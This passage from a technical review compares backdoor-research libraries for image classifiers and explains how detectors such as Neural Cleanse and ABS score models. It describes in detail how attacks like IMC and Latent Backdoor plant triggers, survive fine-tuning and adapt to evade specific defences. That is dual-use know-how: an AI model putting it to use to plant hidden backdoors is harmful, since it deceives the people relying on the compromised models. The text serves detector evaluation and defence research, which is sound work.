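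Released models let two teams test their detectors on the same set. Suppose one team trains 20 backdoored models and its detector flags 16, while another team trains its own 20 and a different detector flags 18. The second detector may be better, or the second team's models may have been easier to recognise. Because training involves randomness, the models could differ in this way even if both teams used the same attack settings. If both teams download the same 20 models, a difference in their results must come from the detectors or from how the teams ran them. The teams can also compare results for each model. Two detectors that each find 16 may miss different models, so using both could catch more than either one alone.

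The teams also need clean models to measure false positives. BackdoorBench's downloads include some, which certain attacks need to generate poisoned data, but a team would have to check that they use the same datasets and networks as the backdoored models. Developers can also adjust a detector until it does well on models they have already seen. The TrojAI contest reduced this problem by withholding details of its attacks.

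Downloads can also disappear or change. According to BackdoorBench's README, an earlier link to the models stopped working and the maintainers have shared the files again. Teams can check that they have the same files by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

BackdoorBench's website has a public leaderboard, and the maintainers promise to release the code, settings and trained models behind its results. A researcher could then recompute a published score from the trained model without repeating the attack. BackdoorBox's README still lists its own benchmark as "coming soon", as did the earlier copy on ecosyste.ms' *BackdoorBox* page.

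### Maintenance and licences

None of the three shows clear signs of frequent maintenance, though the evidence is uneven. As of February 2026, TrojanZoo's latest release was from November 2023. ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source repositories, recorded TrojanZoo's last code change in August 2024. BackdoorBox has no numbered releases, but ecosyste.ms' *backdoor-learning* page lists a change in about March 2025. BackdoorBox's README has since gained two defences published in 2025, REFINE and FLARE. The clearest recent activity for BackdoorBench is the journal article of August 2025, which does not show how actively the code is maintained.

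The software requirements make it hard to run all three in one installation. The setup instructions for BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox use Python 3.8, which is too old for TrojanZoo, and BackdoorBox specifies PyTorch 1.8.0. A user can keep separate installations and move model weights and images between them as files.

BackdoorBench's licence prohibits commercial use, so a company that wants to test a detector for a product may need permission. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBox use versions of the GPL, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code under the same terms.

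### Three cases

| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | BackdoorBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences in the latest paper | 8 and 14 | 20 and 32 | 13 and 10 |
| Attacks and defences in the README, November 2025 | No full list | 16 and 28 | 14 and 11 |
| Current model inspectors | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Current repair methods | 2 | About 15 | 4 |
| Using a new dataset | Write and register a class | Four listed datasets | Load a folder of images |
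| Backdoored models | Train them with scripts | Download or train them | Train them with scripts |
| Public leaderboard | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Latest dated activity | Code change, August 2024 | Journal article, August 2025 | Code change, about March 2025 |
| Licence | GPL | Non-commercial | GPL |

TrojanZoo is the natural choice for comparing model inspectors because it can run five of them on the same models. The selection is old, however. Its documentation dates ABS, Neural Cleanse and TABOR to 2019, so the user would have to add recent inspectors to include them in a comparison. BackdoorBench's downloads could supply extra models, but many use PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the ResNet18 in TrojanZoo's examples, and the user would have to add that network to TrojanZoo before loading the weights. To measure how well an inspector recovers a downloaded model's trigger, the user would also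 need to specify the trigger in TrojanZoo.

**Comparing repair methods.** BackdoorBench has by far the widest choice of repair methods, and its downloadable models give every method the same starting point. It also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that a model assigns to their correct class. If two methods both reduce a model's ASR to 3%, but robust accuracy is 90% after one repair and 40% after the other, the second repaired model still assigns 57% of triggered images to other wrong classes. A fair comparison should also group methods by what they require. According to the 2024 paper, CLP needs only the model, most of the others also need some clean images, and D-BR and EP need the poisoned training data, which someone who downloaded a model would not normally have.

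BackdoorBox requires the least work for testing a new detector on one's own data. The researcher can load a folder of images, choose where the trigger enters and pass the resulting models to a detector outside the library. Its BadNets example trains a clean model alongside the backdoored one, though measuring a false positive rate would take many more clean models. BackdoorBox has no inspector to serve as a baseline, so the researcher would have to run Neural Cleanse from TrojanZoo on the same weights. That requires adding the dataset to TrojanZoo and checking that both libraries process its images the same way.

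## Creating the backdoored models to test on

A detector's score depends partly on the backdoored models in the test. If the attacks behind those models barely work, or all leave the same kind of trace, a mediocre detector can score well. Whoever creates the models therefore needs to know what each attack tries to achieve and how often it succeeds. TrojanZoo is a good example because Pang and colleagues measured its eight attacks under many settings.

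### The trigger formula and the meaning of α

TrojanZoo's trigger formula gives each pixel that the mask m leaves open to the trigger the value (1 − α)x + αp(x). The pattern p(x) can be the same for every image, random, or dependent on the image. In this formula a higher α makes the trigger more visible, but the paper's experiments use α the other way round. Suppose a white trigger, with a pixel value of 255, covers a grey pixel with a value of 100:

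| α | Pixel value by the formula | Pixel value as the experiments use α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (no trigger) | 255 (opaque trigger) |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 255 = 224 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131 |
| 1 | 255 (opaque trigger) | 100 (no trigger) |

The experiments almost certainly treated α as the trigger's transparency, whereas the formula treats it as opacity. BadNets had an ASR of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0, where the formula would add no trigger, and an appendix describes α = 0.3 as more transparent than α = 0. The mismatch goes back at least to the December 2020 version, in which Pang and colleagues printed the same formula and results.

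TrojanZoo's documentation describes `mark_alpha` as the trigger's opacity, which confirms that the code follows the formula. To repeat one of the paper's experiments, a user has to set `mark_alpha` to 1 − α. If the trigger comes from a partly transparent image file, TrojanZoo multiplies the file's opacity by `mark_alpha`, so a half-transparent file with a `mark_alpha` of 0.2 would produce a trigger that is 10% opaque. Saving a few triggered images and looking at them is the quickest way to catch a mistake.

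### Two goals in one objective

Altering images does not create a backdoor by itself. The attacker also has to train the network to respond to the trigger without losing its ordinary abilities. Pang and colleagues write the two goals as a single objective:

min over r ∈ R and θ of E<sub>(x, y) ∈ T</sub> [ ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x ⊕ r), t) + λ ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) ]

T is the training set, x is an image in it, y is the image's correct label, and x ⊕ r is the same image with the trigger r added. The network f has weights θ, and t is the target class. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's output is from a given label, and E is the average over the training set. The first term falls as the network assigns more triggered images to the target class, and the second falls as it labels more clean images correctly. λ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the weights to make the total as small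 as possible. Some attacks also search for the best trigger within R, the set of triggers the attacker is willing to use, such as all 3-by-3-pixel squares with a certain transparency.

With the usual logarithmic loss, a network that gives the target class a probability of 0.20 on a triggered image has a loss of −ln 0.20, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. A large λ would limit this improvement whenever it reduced accuracy on clean images too much.

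In the 2020 version, Pang and colleagues gave only the first term and handled clean images by separately limiting how far the model could change. Some safeguard like this is needed because a network could otherwise minimise the first term by assigning every image to the target class.

The 2022 paper uses the symbol λ in two ways. In the objective, λ multiplies the loss on clean images, but in the experiments on mixing clean and triggered images, it multiplies the loss on triggered ones. A λ of 0.01 would give almost no weight to clean images in the first case and to triggered images in the second. When TrojanZoo's code combines the losses in this way, it uses the poisoning rate as the weight on triggered images, according to its documentation.

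### Eight attacks and what each optimises

BadNets trains the network's weights and optimises nothing else. The attacker picks a trigger in advance and never adjusts it.

Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor changes the architecture by adding a small module that recognises the trigger and overrides the network's prediction. The original network stays intact, so clean accuracy hardly changes, but a user who compares the model with its specification would notice the extra module.

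Three attacks optimise part of the trigger. TrojanNN keeps the trigger's shape and position and adjusts only its pixel values. Reflection Backdoor chooses its reflection image from a pool of candidates. Targeted Backdoor moves the trigger to random positions during training so that it works anywhere in the image. The attacker can then put it where it looks most natural, for instance as a pair of glasses over someone's eyes.

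Latent Backdoor is designed to survive fine-tuning, in which a user retrains a downloaded model for a new task. It targets the network's internal features, the numbers that the final layer uses to choose a class. Training moves the features of triggered images towards the average features of the target class, so the backdoor depends less on the original final layer.

Adversarial Backdoor Embedding is designed to evade defences that look for unusual features. During training, a second network learns to detect whether an image has a trigger from the main network's features, while the main network learns to prevent this.

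Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) adjusts the trigger and the model's weights together. Pang and colleagues classify it as an attack that optimises its trigger while also optimising to survive fine-tuning and evade defences.

Ren Pang, the first author of the TrojanZoo paper, developed IMC with several of the same colleagues, and it has the highest or joint highest ASR in most of the paper's tests. The TrojanZoo repository is also the official code for the IMC paper. Other researchers invented the other seven attacks, which TrojanZoo re-implements, so IMC may have benefited from its inventors' experience. However, IMC's settings are unclear. In the 2022 paper, IMC updates the trigger with projected gradient descent, while TrojanZoo's documentation says it uses Adam. The documentation's code makes one pass of trigger updates per training epoch by default, but the description underneath gives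 the default as 20.

Developers re-implementing an attack may also find that the original paper and code disagree. For Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, TrojanZoo's documentation lists seven conflicts between the inventors' paper and their code. For example, the added module has four layers in the paper and five in the code. After consulting the paper's first author, TrojanZoo's developers followed the code on four points and the paper on three. Their version therefore matches neither source exactly, so a small difference from the published results would not necessarily indicate an error.

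### How the trigger and the data change success

The main results of Pang and colleagues show how much an attack's success depends on the trigger and the images. The transparency in this table follows the experiments' convention, so an 80% transparent trigger is faint:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3×3 trigger, 80% transparent | CIFAR-100, 3×3 trigger, 80% transparent | Ten-class ImageNet, 3×3 trigger, opaque | Ten-class ImageNet, 7×7 trigger, 80% transparent |
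|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 64.5% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 10.3% | 1.0% | 100.0% | No result |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.8% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 52.1% | 42.8% | 94.6% | 11.2% |
| Targeted Backdoor | 11.5% | 23.4% | 82.8% | 11.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 74.3% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 12.0% |
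| IMC | 100.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

Reflection Backdoor's 52.1% on CIFAR-10 is doubtful, because several other experiments in the paper give 79.2% under what seem to be the same conditions.

The trigger's transparency affected the attack success rate (ASR) much more than its size did. When Pang and colleagues enlarged an 80% transparent trigger on CIFAR-10 from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, the ASR of most attacks rose by less than 10 points, though that of Reflection Backdoor rose by more than 30. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor worked only with nearly opaque triggers because its extra module has to recognise the pattern precisely. Optimising the trigger helped most when it was faint. At 90% transparency, a variant of BadNets that adjusted the trigger and the weights together had an ASR more than 60 points higher than ordinary BadNets.

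A trigger's size in pixels means little without the image size. A 3×3 trigger covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image, while a 7×7 trigger covers only 0.1% of a 224×224 ImageNet image. This smaller coverage may partly explain why 7×7 triggers failed on ImageNet for every attack tested except IMC.

Pang and colleagues also tried single-pixel triggers and concluded that one pixel is often enough. On CIFAR-10, one opaque pixel gave an ASR of 90.0% for Adversarial Backdoor Embedding and 99.7% for IMC. They allowed a clean accuracy loss of up to 5% in this experiment, compared with 3% in the tests of trigger size. On the ten-class ImageNet, single-pixel triggers with 30% transparency failed for every attack, so the conclusion holds for small images and opaque pixels but not in general.

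The trigger's shape matters too. Scattering BadNets' nine trigger pixels across the image, instead of keeping them in a square, raised its ASR from 72.4% to 97.6%. TrojanNN's ASR rose from 91.5% to 98.5%, while those of Latent Backdoor and IMC fell slightly from 100%. Pang and colleagues suggest that scattering gives attacks more room for optimisation, but that can't explain the gain for BadNets, which doesn't optimise its trigger. TrojanZoo users can scatter a trigger with the `mark_scattered` option, which chooses the positions once and uses them for every image.

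BadNets' ASR fell from 72.4% on CIFAR-10 to 64.5% on CIFAR-100, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes. Part of the drop probably comes from how they calculated ASR. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor failed on both datasets, yet its ASR was 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, about the share of images in each class. This suggests that the test images included members of the target class. If the model labelled all of these as the target class, excluding them would reduce BadNets' ASR to about 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, and the difference would shrink from 7.9 points to 5.2.

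### Fine-tuning and other training choices

A user who downloads a model often retrains it. Pang and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 with no fine-tuning, with partial fine-tuning, which retrains only the final classifier, and with full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network:

| Attack | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
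| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Partial fine-tuning barely affects any of these backdoors, because the features they rely on stay the same. TrojanNN is stronger than BadNets before full fine-tuning but slightly weaker afterwards. Latent Backdoor survives well, even though TrojanZoo's version leaves out the original's teacher-to-student transfer. Anyone testing detectors on models that users have fully retrained should therefore measure the ASR after retraining, since it may be very different from the earlier figure.

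The ranking of the attacks changes again when the attacker and the user have different datasets. When the attacker had ImageNet and the user had CIFAR-10, BadNets with an opaque trigger kept an ASR of 77.0%, while TrojanNN had 26.9%, IMC 14.3% and Latent Backdoor 10.0%. With the datasets swapped, none of the five attacks exceeded 10%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks fit their triggers too closely to the original training data.

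Whether the attacker retrains a clean model or trains a backdoored one from scratch makes a smaller difference. Attackers commonly retrain, as TrojanZoo's example commands do, but training from scratch raised TrojanNN's ASR from 91.5% to 98.9% and BadNets' from 72.4% to 76.9%. IMC's ASR stayed at 100%, while its loss of clean accuracy fell from 2.8 points to 0.9. Of the three networks in the paper, ResNet was the most vulnerable and VGG the least, although Latent Backdoor, IMC and Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor worked about equally well on all of them.

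The way a program mixes clean and triggered images affects even the strongest attacks. Latent Backdoor and IMC both reached 100% when TrojanZoo added triggered images to every batch. When it mixed them into the whole dataset once, Latent Backdoor led 99.6% to 92.0%. When it combined separate losses with a weight of 0.01, IMC led 96.5% to 33.6%. A comparison that used only one of these mixing methods could have found a tie or a win for either attack.

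Pang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of dataset mixing to the uneven number of triggered images from batch to batch. With a poisoning rate of 1% and batches of 100, an average batch would contain one triggered image, but about 37% of batches would contain none. TrojanZoo's batch method also puts each triggered image in the same batch as its clean original, which may help the network learn that the trigger is the only difference.

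Their explanation for the poor results of combining losses is less convincing. They argue that a weight of 0.01 makes the training steps on triggered images too small. But if the program averages the loss over a batch, as is usual, a batch with 1% triggered images also gives them about 1% of the total weight. So step size alone doesn't explain the large gap between the two methods.

### How a weak attack can flatter a defence

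Some attacks rarely succeed even without a defence. BadNets with the faint 7×7 trigger on ImageNet had an ASR of only 11.4%. If a repair method left the ASR at 11%, a paper that reported only the final figure could make the method look successful, though there was almost nothing to repair.

A failed attack can make a detector's score too low or too high. The trigger may leave so little trace in the model that a model inspector reasonably reports it as clean, which the test counts as a missed backdoor. An input filter may also flag a conspicuous trigger that the model ignores, and the test then counts a harmless image as a stopped attack. Testers can avoid both problems by setting a minimum attack success rate (ASR) before running any detector and reporting how many models fell short of it.

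Other attacks succeed almost every time but aren't designed to be hidden. A detector that finds 19 of 20 models with an opaque BadNets square has passed an easy test, and this is little evidence that it would catch an attacker who optimises the trigger. But a higher ASR doesn't always make an attack harder to detect. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse gave IMC a less suspicious score than BadNets, while STRIP detected IMC's triggers far more often than those of BadNets. Testers therefore need several attacks, because which one is hardest to detect depends on the detector.

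### Testing in four stages

Pang and colleagues recommend an order of increasing difficulty:

1. Attacks that train only the model, such as BadNets.
2. Attacks that also optimise part of the trigger, such as TrojanNN.
3. Attacks that optimise the trigger and the model together, such as IMC.
4. Adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defence in the test.

The paper calls this a strategy for testing a new attack, but the last stage makes sense only for testing a defence. The order also saves work, since a detector that fails against BadNets hardly needs an elaborate test. TrojanZoo makes the first three stages easy to run. In its README, the example commands for BadNets and IMC differ only in the name of the attack.

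For the fourth stage, Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to one defence from each of their four categories: Manifold Projection (which reconstructs each input before the model classifies it), Adversarial Retraining, the input filter STRIP and the model inspector ABS. The adaptive version did clearly better than ordinary IMC against all four. With a 6×6 trigger, it raised the ASR against Manifold Projection by 80 points and lowered STRIP's true positive rate by more than 0.85. A drop that large means STRIP went from detecting more than 85% of triggered images to detecting less than 15%. The advantage grew with trigger size.

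The experiment covers one basic attack and four defences, with opaque triggers, and supports only the conclusion that most existing defences are potentially evadable. The other eight defences in the evaluation might have performed better or worse. The 2020 version of the paper also reported a more hopeful result, that combining complementary defences made them much more robust. The 2022 version mentions such combinations only as a direction for future research.

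A fixed attack library can't test a new detector against attacks designed to evade that detector, because the library's attacks were created before the detector. Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, for example, aims to evade defences that look for separable features, which gives it no particular advantage against a detector that looks for something else. Downloaded models have the same limitation, because their backdoors were already in place when the detector's designer began work.

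A library can still make the test easier. IMC gives a tester a flexible attack to start from, and the framework supplies the data, the clean models and the metrics. Someone then has to study the new detector and design the attack. If the detector's inventors do this themselves, they have little reason to search hard for a way around their own method. A detector that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one from another team. Publishing the adaptive attack along with the detector at least lets others judge how serious the attempt was.

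### Where attacks leave traces

Several strong attacks can still be a poor test of a detector if they all leave the evidence it looks for. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured such evidence for ten attacks. They measured how much the trigger changes the input image and how clearly triggered images separate from clean ones in the network's internal features. They also searched the parameters for a few channels, or groups of related neurons, that respond strongly to the trigger or have an unusually strong influence on later layers.

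They tested the attacks on four image datasets, mainly with ResNet18, and summarised the size of the traces by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Attacks in the study | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch or blended image | BadNets, Blend | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Nearly invisible trigger | WaNet, BppAttack | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to avoid feature separation | Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
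| Clean-label | Narcissus, Grond | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or the model | DFST, DFBA | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

BppAttack, which slightly reduces the precision of an image's colours, changed the input least. Adap-Patch left the smallest traces in the features, and Grond left the smallest in the parameters.

DFBA plants its backdoor in a single channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, the study's measure of a channel's greatest possible influence was 17.8 for DFBA, 6.1 for a clean model and 3.6 for Grond. A detector that flagged high values would therefore rate Grond's model as less suspicious than the clean one. But by one common measure of distance, Grond's trigger changed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images about three times as much as BppAttack's did.

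Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether input, feature and parameter measures rank attacks in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Within each dataset, input measures agreed fairly well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.69. The average was −0.09 between input and feature measures, and −0.28 between input and parameter measures. Feature and parameter measures agreed moderately, at 0.42. A nearly invisible trigger therefore does not guarantee a hidden backdoor, and may even go with one that is more conspicuous inside the network.

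The researchers tested ten defences on two of the datasets, controlling for differences between the datasets and in the attacks' original ASR. Attacks that left smaller traces tended to be better at evading defences that relied on that kind of trace. For instance, attacks that changed the input less did better against defences that try to reconstruct the trigger, while traces in the parameters mattered more against methods that prune or repair the network. No single measure predicted success against every defence.

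A defender may not be able to find a trace that is large in the study, because some of the measurements require the true trigger, poisoned data or a clean model for comparison, which they usually lack. The study is more useful for choosing varied attacks than for ranking them by how hard they are to detect.

Failed attacks can also look stealthy. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, BppAttack had an ASR of 1.0% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. Its trigger hardly changed the network's activity (0.4 on the study's measure) because the model had almost no working backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was 73.6% and the change in activity was 59.2. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their ranking without attacks whose ASR was below 60%, and then without those below 80%, and the same attacks left the smallest traces each time. However, the stricter limit removed 25 of the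 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, and left only one each for Adap-Patch and Grond.

The failed BppAttack also shows that ASRs from different studies may not be directly comparable. An ASR of 1.0% on ten classes is possible only if the calculation excludes most or all images of the target class, whereas Pang and colleagues apparently included them.

A tester can use these results to choose attacks that challenge a detector's assumptions. For a detector that looks for separate groups of features, BadNets is an easy case and Adap-Patch a much harder one. Grond is a similarly hard case for a detector that examines channels. The tester should also include attacks that leave the evidence the detector expects, because otherwise they couldn't tell from a poor score whether its basic method works at all.

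TrojanZoo alone offers less variety of this kind. Of the eight attacks it lists, only BadNets appears under the same name in the study. The trigger formula allows nearly invisible changes to a whole image, since the pattern p(x) can depend on the image and the mask can let it cover every pixel. A user could add such a trigger through `add_mark_fn`, a custom function that TrojanZoo's trigger class accepts, but this does not supply the special training that some of the attacks need. Tajalli and colleagues have published their backdoored ResNet18 models and poisoned data for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, and using these may be easier than adding the missing attacks to TrojanZoo.

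The tester has to check the ASR of each model, whatever its source. A higher poisoning rate doesn't always produce a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% with 0.3% of the data poisoned and only 30.1% with 5%. An attack that works on one network may also fail on another. With 5% of the data poisoned, WaNet, which slightly warps the image, had an ASR of 98.5% on ResNet18 but 22.1% on ViT-Small, which has a different design called a transformer. BppAttack's ASR fell from 99.8% to 3.5%, while that of BadNets stayed at 100%.

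## Running detectors and reading their scores

Testers run detectors on backdoored models once they have models whose attacks work. TrojanZoo's model inspectors score each class of a model, while its input filters give a yes-or-no result for each image. Both depend on a threshold, and two programs with slightly different formulas can produce opposite results for the same model.

### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

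Making a clean model classify every image as an airplane usually requires large changes to the images. If a model has a backdoor with "airplane" as its target class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on all images is no larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest working trigger for each class and flags any class whose trigger is much smaller than the rest.

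The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask's values run from 0, which leaves a pixel unchanged, to 1, which replaces it. (TrojanZoo's trigger formula uses 0 and 1 the other way round.) *Neural Cleanse* gives this objective:

min over m and Δ of ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ)) + λ|m|

Here x is a clean image, f is the model, and the loss ℓ is small when the model assigns the altered image to class t. The trigger's size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ is the weight given to size. Suppose two candidate triggers, with sizes of 9 and 60, both give class t a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01. With λ at 0.001, the weight Pang and colleagues list for their experiments, the totals are 0.019 and 0.070, so the search favours the smaller trigger.

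Too large a λ shrinks the mask until the trigger stops working, while too small a λ leaves the mask larger than necessary. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search to keep the trigger working on more than 99% of images. TrojanZoo's version multiplies λ by 1.5 to raise it and divides it by about 1.84 to lower it.

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse to test new attacks, but not always in this form. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, keeps the size weight fixed at 0.02, adds a small penalty for uneven masks, and stops when the average confidence in the target class reaches 0.99.

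According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search for a trigger can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patch triggers it was designed to find. It can also find a highly effective trigger for a class that no attacker targeted. On CIFAR-10, one recovered trigger looked like an airplane and made the model predict "airplane".

### Calculating the anomaly index

Neural Cleanse needs a rule for deciding when a recovered trigger is unusually small. Suppose that nine classes of a ten-class model have recovered triggers with sizes of 42, 45, 38, 47, 41, 44, 40, 46 and 43, and the tenth has a size of 9. The tenth class's anomaly index takes four steps to calculate:

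1. Find the median of the ten sizes. The middle two are 42 and 43, so the median is 42.5.
2. Find each size's distance from 42.5. In rising order, the distances are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 33.5.
3. Find the median of these distances, which is 2.5. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
4. Divide the tenth class's distance by the MAD: 33.5 / 2.5 = 13.4.

Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely affects them. The same ten sizes have a mean of 39.5 and a standard deviation of 10.5, largely because of the 9, so the tenth class would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

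*Neural Cleanse* also multiplies the MAD by a constant, 1.4826, which reduces the index in the example to 9.0. The scaled MAD estimates the standard deviation of normally distributed data, as explained in *mad*, a manual page in R Documentation for the statistics language R. Half of all values in such data lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, and 1 / 0.6745 is 1.4826.

The usual threshold is 2, so the constant doesn't affect whether a class with a trigger of size 9 is flagged. If the tenth trigger had a size of 36 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and its distance from the median would be 6.5. The index would be 2.6 without the constant, which flags the class, and 1.75 with it, which doesn't.

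It is unclear which version TrojanZoo uses. Pang and colleagues define the index as the distance from the median divided by the MAD, and do not mention the constant. But they write that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being anomalous, a figure that assumes the constant is included. TrojanZoo's documentation of its model inspectors doesn't give the formula. A user can find out by running the ten sizes above through the installed code and checking whether the index for the tenth class is 13.4 or 9.0.

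*Neural Cleanse* considers only outliers with unusually small triggers, because an unusually large one is no sign of a backdoor. If the tenth trigger had a size of 80, its index would be 14.6 without the constant, and a program that takes the largest index of any class would flag the model by mistake.

A clean model can have an index above 2 by chance, because it has many classes and any of them can look unusual. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) therefore misapplies the 95% figure when it describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If trigger sizes varied independently and followed a normal distribution, each clean class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance that at least one class does so would be about 21% for ten classes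 and 63% for 43 classes. Without the constant, a threshold of 2 is equivalent to only 1.35 standard deviations, and the chance for ten classes rises to about 60%. Real trigger sizes may not follow a normal distribution, so a tester has to measure the false positive rate on clean models.

### ABS and three other inspectors

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts from the network's neurons. It looks for a neuron that can push the model towards one class almost by itself:

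1. Run a few clean images through the model.
2. Change the activation of one neuron at a time, hold the others steady, and record how the score of each class changes.
3. Select the neurons that raise one class far more than any other.
4. For each selected neuron, search for a trigger that activates it strongly while the other neurons behave normally.
5. Add the recovered trigger to clean images and check whether the model assigns them to the suspected class.

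By default, TrojanZoo's version of ABS keeps the 20 most suspicious neurons, allows 1,000 rounds of trigger search and sets a maximum trigger size of 16. ABS works best when a backdoor depends on one or a few neurons. An attacker who knows about ABS can train the model so that the backdoor doesn't depend on so few. Pang and colleagues did this in their adaptive version of IMC by adding ABS's search objective to the model's training.

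TABOR adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse's search. They discourage triggers that are large, scattered or placed over the main object in the image, since these are less likely to be an attacker's.

DeepInspect trains a second network to generate a trigger for each class and then looks for an unusually small trigger. The original method first reconstructs substitute training data from the model, so the defender needs no clean images. TrojanZoo's version has a setting for the fraction of the dataset to sample, which suggests it uses real images instead.

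NeuronInspect looks for a backdoor's target class without recovering the trigger. It produces heatmaps showing which parts of clean images support each class, then measures how sparse and smooth the heatmaps are and how much they persist from image to image. A class with unusual values on these measures is a possible target.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) reports that ABS and TABOR both build on Neural Cleanse's separation of a trigger into a mask and a pattern. All three may therefore miss a trigger because of a shared weakness in the search, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

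### What the average index leaves out

Pang and colleagues ran the five inspectors on ten backdoored models for each attack and averaged the anomaly index of the target class. The ± figures are probably standard deviations, as in their other results:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | NeuronInspect | DeepInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 ± 0.65 | 3.26 ± 0.77 | 3.02 ± 0.81 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
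| TrojanNN | 2.69 ± 0.47 | 2.49 ± 0.49 | 4.16 ± 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.48 ± 0.51 | 2.32 ± 0.51 | 4.10 ± 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 2.44 ± 0.38 | 2.15 ± 0.29 | 15.55 ± 6.59 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 ± 0.20 | 2.01 ± 0.63 | 2.88 ± 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | Not applicable | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.67 ± 0.51 | 2.44 ± 0.22 | 8.45 ± 3.22 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
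| IMC | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 1.89 ± 0.19 | 3.15 ± 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

ABS has the highest average score for six of the seven attacks it was tested on, and Pang and colleagues conclude that it is highly effective. IMC's average score is below 2 with every inspector except ABS. They attribute this to IMC's joint optimisation, which disturbs the model less. Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor escapes detection because its backdoor is in the module it adds.

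If the averages don't include the constant 1.4826, dividing them by it would leave Neural Cleanse and TABOR above 2 only for BadNets, at 2.08 and 2.20. ABS would fall just below 2 for Latent Backdoor but stay above 2 for the other six attacks.

Even when the index is computed with the right formula, its average doesn't determine the detection rate. If ten backdoored models all have an index of 3, a threshold of 2 catches all of them. If five have an index of 5 and five have an index of 1, the average is still 3, but the same threshold catches only half.

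The standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the unreported detection rates. If the scores followed a normal distribution, Neural Cleanse would flag about 95% of the BadNets models, 73% of the Latent Backdoor models and 9% of the IMC models. TABOR, which averaged 2.01 on Latent Backdoor, would flag about half of those models. With only ten models per attack, the actual counts could be quite different, and publishing them would have been more informative than publishing the averages.

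A larger index does not necessarily mean better detection either. With a threshold of 2, a detector that gives every backdoored model an index of 3 catches as many as one that gives them all 15. The index also depends on how much the other classes vary. In the earlier example, halving the MAD would roughly double the tenth class's index, even with the same recovered trigger. ABS's 15.55 for Targeted Backdoor may therefore reflect the other nine classes as much as the target class.

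The most important omission from Pang and colleagues' results is the scores of clean models. They say they use a clean model's largest index to measure false positives, and the caption of the results mentions clean models. If ABS also gave clean models an index of about 3, its result for BadNets would not be evidence that it can detect the attack. Nothing suggests that it did, but readers can't rule it out from the published figures.

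A small test in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows how much clean models' scores can matter. Neural Cleanse gave two backdoored CIFAR-10 models maximum indices of 0.81 and 1.65, and a clean model 1.32. The usual threshold of 2 misses both backdoors. A threshold of 1.5 would catch one, but any threshold low enough to catch the other would also flag the clean model. One clean model is too few to show whether 1.5 would avoid false positives in general. *Neural Cleanse* reported a clearer separation for six pairs of models, with every backdoored model above 3 and every clean one below 2.

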